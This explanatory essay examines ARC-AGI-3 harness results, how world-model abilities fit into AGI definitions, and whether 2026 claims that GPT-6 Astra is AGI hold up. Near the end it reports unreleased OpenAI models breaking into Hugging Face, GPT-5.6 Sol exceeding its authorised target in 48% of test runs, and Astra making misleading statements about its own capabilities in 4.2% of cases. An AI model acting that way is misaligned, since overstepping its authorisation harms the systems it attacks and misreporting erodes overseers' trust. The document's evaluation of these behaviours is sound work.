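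The score counts only actions in the game, not thinking. A system that can predict the result of a move without making it therefore has a large advantage over one that tries everything, which makes the score evidence about world models.

The human baseline is stricter than the typical tester's performance because it leaves out people who didn't finish. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. If four people out of ten finish in 20, 24, 30 and 45 actions, the baseline is 30, the third-best result. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game can be solved by some people, not necessarily the same ones. OpenAI's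 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for Astra on 55 private games, one for each of two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

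| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both setups use maximum effort.

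The standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies and tests whether a model can write down what it will need later. The adapter shows what the model can do with the memory features it was designed to use. The gap between the two results shows that Astra could work out the rules of nearly every game but often failed to preserve in its notes what it had learned.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from ARC Prize's own harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. But The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's effect. OpenAI had already tried the same two memory features with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they raised its score on the easier public games from 13.3% to only 38.3%. Most of the rise to 99.9% must therefore come from a better model.

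The adapter also differs from a harness built for particular games because it contains no advice about the games. In early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. Because that median excludes people who didn't finish, Astra outperformed well over half of all testers on most levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it could finish a game, but this was wrong for Astra.

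Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate experiment, where Astra could also write and run programs, it wrote one to solve the maze in tu93, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This is an explicit world model by almost any definition. Astra built it for a game it had just encountered, which complicates the debate about whether developers should build one in. The human testers had no programming tools, so their results aren't comparable with those from this experiment.

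Other leading models have since caught up. Besides GPT-6.2's 100%, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all in November 2026. The page doesn't name the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's result with the adapter, so the other top scores probably came from harnesses with similar features. The benchmark can no longer separate the best models from each other, but it still separates them from weaker ones such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles and only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

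High scores could partly reflect practice on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private games differ from the public ones to make such practice less useful, but developers can generate their own games for practice. Testing the same models on a new type of game would show how far the skill extends.

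### Where the definitions put these abilities

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues give world models a score of their own. They spread the relevant abilities over several categories.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what causes what, such as that a dropped glass bottle will break | General knowledge | Memory |
| Noticing that an event in a video is physically implausible | Visual processing | Perception |
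| Keeping track of one's location | Working memory | Memory |
| Working out unstated rules from feedback | On-the-spot reasoning | Learning |
| Planning a series of actions | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |

Burnell and colleagues explicitly put world knowledge under memory and planning under executive functions. Knowledge of causes and everyday physics is a kind of world knowledge, so it belongs under memory too. The other entries in their column follow from their general descriptions of each faculty.

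Spreading the abilities across categories makes sense for definitions concerned with what a system can do rather than how it does it, but a system can pass each test separately without connecting what it knows. A robot might answer correctly that a tilted cup spills, recognize that a video of water flowing uphill is impossible, and plan an efficient route across a room, yet still carry a full cup at an angle. Evaluators could check for this without adding another category by presenting the same situation as a description, a picture and a task, and seeing whether the system's predictions and actions agree.

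### A model of which world?

The taxi and orbit experiments are evidence that a system can predict well without having a world model. A system that has a world model does not necessarily understand the world, because every world model covers only part of it. As Zhu points out, a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose, and even two kitchens can differ in their layout, their objects and how those objects behave.

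Astra's success shows that it can quickly build a good model of a small, unfamiliar game. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of real life. The games also don't change until the player acts. In a kitchen, a pan keeps heating while the cook thinks, a cupboard hides its contents, and a broken egg can't be made whole. A system might play tu93 very well without knowing how to handle physical objects, such as how hard to grip an egg.

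Anyone who claims that a system has a world model should therefore specify which world, and which predictions the model is good enough to make. For a kitchen robot, evaluators could use all three kinds of test. They could look for an internal signal that the pan is hot, then change that signal and see whether the robot still reaches for a cloth. They could check whether the robot makes the same plan if it filled the kettle before slicing the bread or after. They could also move the robot to a kitchen it has never seen, then count how many actions it needs to make breakfast and how many eggs it accidentally breaks.

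## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither named a definition or a test, so judging their claims requires choosing definitions and comparing each one with the evidence about Astra.

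### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's remarks vary in strength. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release on September 3, he said "we're into the AGI era now" but left open whether Astra, the model before it or the next one would cross the line. He went further at the briefing, where Live Science quotes him as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Android Authority quotes him more plainly as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", but notes that he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

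Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, summed this up as "yes-ish". Headlines were less careful, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The AGI Society's report of September 10 examines the claims in detail, but it links the quotation "I do think we're there" to the Stratechery interview, where Brockman doesn't say it.

Saying that an era has begun is also different from saying that a system has passed a test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares the claim about an era to saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked many of today's features. That claim may turn out to be fair for Astra, but no measurement made in September 2026 could confirm or refute it.

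The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it describes as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter actually refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Brockman cites neither version in his quoted remarks. He came closer to a definition earlier in the year, when he put himself "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. At that time, he expected AGI to be jagged, but with a floor high enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Evaluators can at least compare Astra's results with that standard.

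In his September post, Huang declared without qualification that AGI had arrived. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that it had been achieved. His test then was whether an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Shortly before the September post, he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived in September, so Huang had either changed his definition or been wrong the first time.

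Nvidia also had a lot to gain. It had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built the data centre there. None of this makes the claim false, as The Next Web points out, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

### Six questions to ask

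The same six questions apply to any announcement that AGI has arrived. The last column uses *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page with the model's test results.

| Question | What Brockman and Huang specified | What the launch results add |
|---|---|---|
| Which definition of AGI? | None | None |
| Which tasks? | None, though Brockman stressed computer use | Mostly software, mathematics, science, security and office work |
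| Compared with which people? | None | Other AI models, except on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Which system, in which harness? | Astra, with no harness named | Several different setups |
| How consistent does it have to be? | Nothing | The best score at any effort setting |
| Who tested it? | Nobody | Mostly OpenAI; ARC Prize ran its own tests |

The largest gap is that OpenAI's tables give scores for six models but none for humans. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. A typical office worker might score 20% or 90% on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether Astra is far better or far worse than that worker.

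The setup varies from test to test. For one coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, such as avoiding unnecessary test files and following a project's existing conventions. This is reasonable because programmers give such instructions too, but the score is for Astra with those instructions. OpenAI also warns that results from its research environment may differ slightly from what people get in ChatGPT.

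Consistency is harder to judge from published scores, but arithmetic sometimes helps. SRE-Bench asks a model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. If 88% is its average over the four attempts, it must have solved between 54% and 84% of the tasks on all four. The low figure applies if it failed only once on each task where its results varied, and the high figure applies if it succeeded only once. This range matters more than the 99.2% to a company that needs the right answer on the first try.

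### From 97.6% to 41.4%, and lower

The AGI Society's report compares Astra with the many tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It finds that no test is generally accepted. The report has no evidence from Astra for the imitation game or the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, so it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both.

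For newer tests, it quotes OpenAI's results, which range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's tables also include scores below 41.4%.

| Test | Subject | Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 100% | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
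| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | Using a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
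| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | The same, with recently found flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GeneBench Pro | Science | 37.1% | 32.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Averaging these numbers, or treating their spread as a jagged profile like the AGI score's, would be a mistake because each test's designers choose its difficulty. Astra may well be better at mathematics than at office work by human standards, but its scores of 97.6% and 41.4% don't establish that.

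The two ExploitBench results are more informative because they concern the same skill. OpenAI built the second test from recently discovered flaws because the older ones might have appeared in Astra's training data. Astra scored 100% on the older flaws and 39% on the newer ones, while its predecessor scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a perfect score on a public test doesn't mean that a system has mastered the skill.

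These results give little support to the claim that Astra meets Brockman's earlier standard, which requires a system to handle almost any intellectual task on a computer. Astra scored between 41% and 73% on the tests closest to that standard, OSWorld, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. These tests are deliberately hard, so a system could fail many of their tasks and still handle nearly everything an ordinary user asks for, but showing this would require testing it on ordinary tasks.

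Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI would also need to explain why other models don't qualify. OpenAI's table includes an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis that combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2 on it, barely above its predecessor's 60.9 and behind three of Anthropic's models, the best of which scored 65.7. Those three would therefore also pass any threshold on the index that Astra passes. A definition that only Astra meets would have to give a lot of weight to something it does unusually well, perhaps ARC-AGI-3 or computer use. Brockman seems to favour computer use, since Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks it could be considered the start of the AGI era. But Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by only 2.4 points on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

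### What Astra did and what other models did

Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. That is still impressive, but it is a different ability from finding the proof, so the solution is weaker evidence for Brockman's claim than if Astra had found the proof itself.

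Astra's own mathematical work was on prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best proven bound was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, one term of which had not been improved in more than 80 years.

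The distinction also applies to bad news. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, so the attack isn't direct evidence of how Astra behaves. OpenAI built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

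The claim could also be about OpenAI rather than Astra. Axios describes Brockman as believing that OpenAI has reached AGI, and a company with several strong models can do more than any one of them. The Navier–Stokes proof would then count. But if a definition requires one system to have all the abilities, combining the best results of several systems doesn't meet it.

### Where Astra stands under each definition

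Here "untested" means that nobody has published the result that the definition requires.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | Met | None needed; models had met it by 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | Untested | Astra and professionals doing the same sample of paid work |
| Google DeepMind's Level 1 (Emerging) | Met | None needed |
| Google DeepMind's Level 2 (Competent) | Untested | An agreed list of tasks, with scores from skilled adults |
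| AGI score of 100% | Untested, probably not met | Recalling earlier material in a new session |
| Above the median on all ten faculties | Untested | The full protocol, with a representative sample of adults |
| All human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Not met | Continual learning, then a long search for other gaps |

OpenAI's GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals in many occupations, would help judge whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in the company's charter. OpenAI left it out of Astra's launch results, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* gives this as one reason to doubt how much the launch proves about AGI. Even a very good GDPval score wouldn't quite settle the matter, because doing separate tasks well is easier than holding down a job. A better test would use a fixed list of the paid work done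 in a given year, sample from it in proportion to wages, and have Astra and experienced workers do the same assignments over several weeks.

Astra easily meets Level 1 of the DeepMind scale, which requires only doing as well as an unskilled person at most non-physical tasks. Its mathematics would probably earn a very high rating as a narrow skill. Level 2 requires reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and the launch page has almost no comparisons with skilled adults. Legg thought it was premature to declare AGI, but that is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, so it is fairer to call Astra untested at Level 2.

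Under the AGI score, a system needs full marks on ten abilities to count as AGI, and the most doubtful one for Astra is storing memories for later sessions. OpenAI has given Astra a new way to keep notes when its context window fills up during long programming jobs, and Astra can also search the earlier windows. The feature, which was experimental at launch, should help with a job that lasts for days, but the storage tests begin with a fresh session. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, says that what Astra learns "dies with the run". If so, Astra would get nothing for storage and could score at most 90%.

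Brockman told Stratechery that it didn't matter whether a system remembered things in its network or in a scratchpad, as long as it could learn and adapt to its user. He is right under a capability-based definition, so an evaluator could let Astra keep its notes during the AGI score's cipher test. A pass would show that the notes worked, but Astra would still need full marks on everything else to count as AGI.

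The launch results provide some evidence on a few of the ten faculties. Astra scored 92.7% at finding items on a computer screen without tools, which is part of perception. In one internal test, it made misleading statements about its own capabilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, which is some evidence of better self-knowledge. The results include little on attention or social cognition. Only ARC-AGI-3 includes a group of people who did the same tasks, and it covers a small part of learning and planning.

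An evaluator may not have to run the whole protocol. One bad result is enough to show that Astra isn't above the median on all ten faculties, so it makes sense to start with the weakest-looking faculty and stop if the system clearly falls short. Similarly, an evaluator can reach a verdict under Hassabis's definition even though nobody has run its tests, because he rules out any system that doesn't continually learn.

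### The ten tasks in a bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He pointed instead to a list of ten tasks from a bet that he had made around the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The tasks are:

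1. Follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Write engaging short biographies without obvious false statements.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
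7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if a panel judged that AI could do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage breaks even on average only if AI has about a 91% chance of succeeding.

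Marcus estimated that Astra might complete one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The best evidence is ARC-AGI-3 for the video game task and Astra's help in checking the Navier–Stokes result for the proof task. Neither is quite conclusive, because the ARC games are small and simple, and checking one proof doesn't show that Astra can convert any proof in the literature. Legal briefs would be fairly easy to test, since a lawyer can look up every case that a brief cites. The verdict under this standard is therefore "not met", but it rests on the opinion of Marcus, who has a stake in the bet.

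Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. This is fair for the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, which hardly anyone could do. A system has to pass eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of those three. Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate by helping to write the definition behind the AGI score and then appealing to a different list, but that list comes from a bet made before the definition. Marcus does have two standards, and a system might meet one years before the other, but both are written down, unlike Huang's.

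### Those who say it is here

Forrester thinks AGI has arrived and, unlike the two executives, had published its criteria a year earlier. In August 2025, it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected AGI to come in four stages, starting with "competent". Forrester judges that Astra has reached this first stage because it wrote its own programs to solve unfamiliar games, learned within a session, and can clarify a goal by asking questions, though unreliably.

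Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but its first stage sets a very low bar. It requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that begins with acting autonomously across domains. A good accounting program under close supervision might come close to qualifying. Forrester's "competent" is also unrelated to Google DeepMind's Level 2, which has the same name.

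Agüera y Arcas argues more simply that AGI arrived with the first language models. He told Musser that a language model's linguistic and reasoning abilities cannot be cleanly separated, and today's models can also call on other software where they are weak. On his view, AGI existed several years before Huang announced it, and Astra is a better version of it.

*Nature* had already published a comment in 2026 saying that AI was generally intelligent, followed by a reply from Marcus and two colleagues. A longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, objects that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The ExploitBench results illustrate this danger well. The objection is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, whose designers kept most of the games private to test flexibility, although only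 within small invented worlds.

ARC Prize, which ran that test, called Astra meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop thinks the main remaining gap is invention, and the next version of the benchmark will focus on it, according to Bauschard. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a very specific part of AGI. He thinks the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test. If he is right, evaluators will always need a group of tests and a rule for combining them, and choosing these requires a definition of AGI.

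### Models released since Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have caught up with the earlier Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who called that model an AGI mainly because of its result on this test should now say the same of the other three.

The "untested" verdicts also apply to these newer models, although the models may be closer to passing. A claim about one of them would need to name the version and give results for it, because evidence about GPT-6 Astra in September doesn't automatically apply to GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

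### What depends on the word

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether AGI was declared, because Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology. Even when OpenAI could make that declaration alone, the decision belonged to the company, so the personal opinion of Brockman, its president, would not have been enough. Astra's scores would not have mattered under the reported $100 billion profit test. If OpenAI had made the declaration, a court might have had to decide which definition applied.

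The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, so by September nothing in their agreement depended on whether AGI had arrived. When asked at the launch whether Astra was AGI, Brockman said that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority. He was freer to say "we're there" in September than he would have been a year earlier, when the remark might have raised legal questions for both companies.

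The term "AGI" can still help to sell things. Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 Nvidia chips were on the way, and The Next Web notes that Crusoe, which was trying to raise about $3 billion, had a stronger pitch to lenders if it had built the birthplace of AGI. Investors in general seem to have been less impressed. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why investors didn't care.

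Forrester suggests that companies write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard in place of "frontier model" and see whether it changes their plans. The new label probably shouldn't change them. A firm that wants to automate its invoices needs to know how often Astra gets them right and whether someone notices when it doesn't, and it can't learn either from the label.

OpenAI's safety decisions also didn't depend on whether Astra was called AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, which could be true whether or not Astra is AGI. Before the launch, OpenAI had slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing because it might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety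 framework. Broadly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level, released it first to a limited set of organisations, and restricted its most powerful security abilities to a small group of trusted testers.
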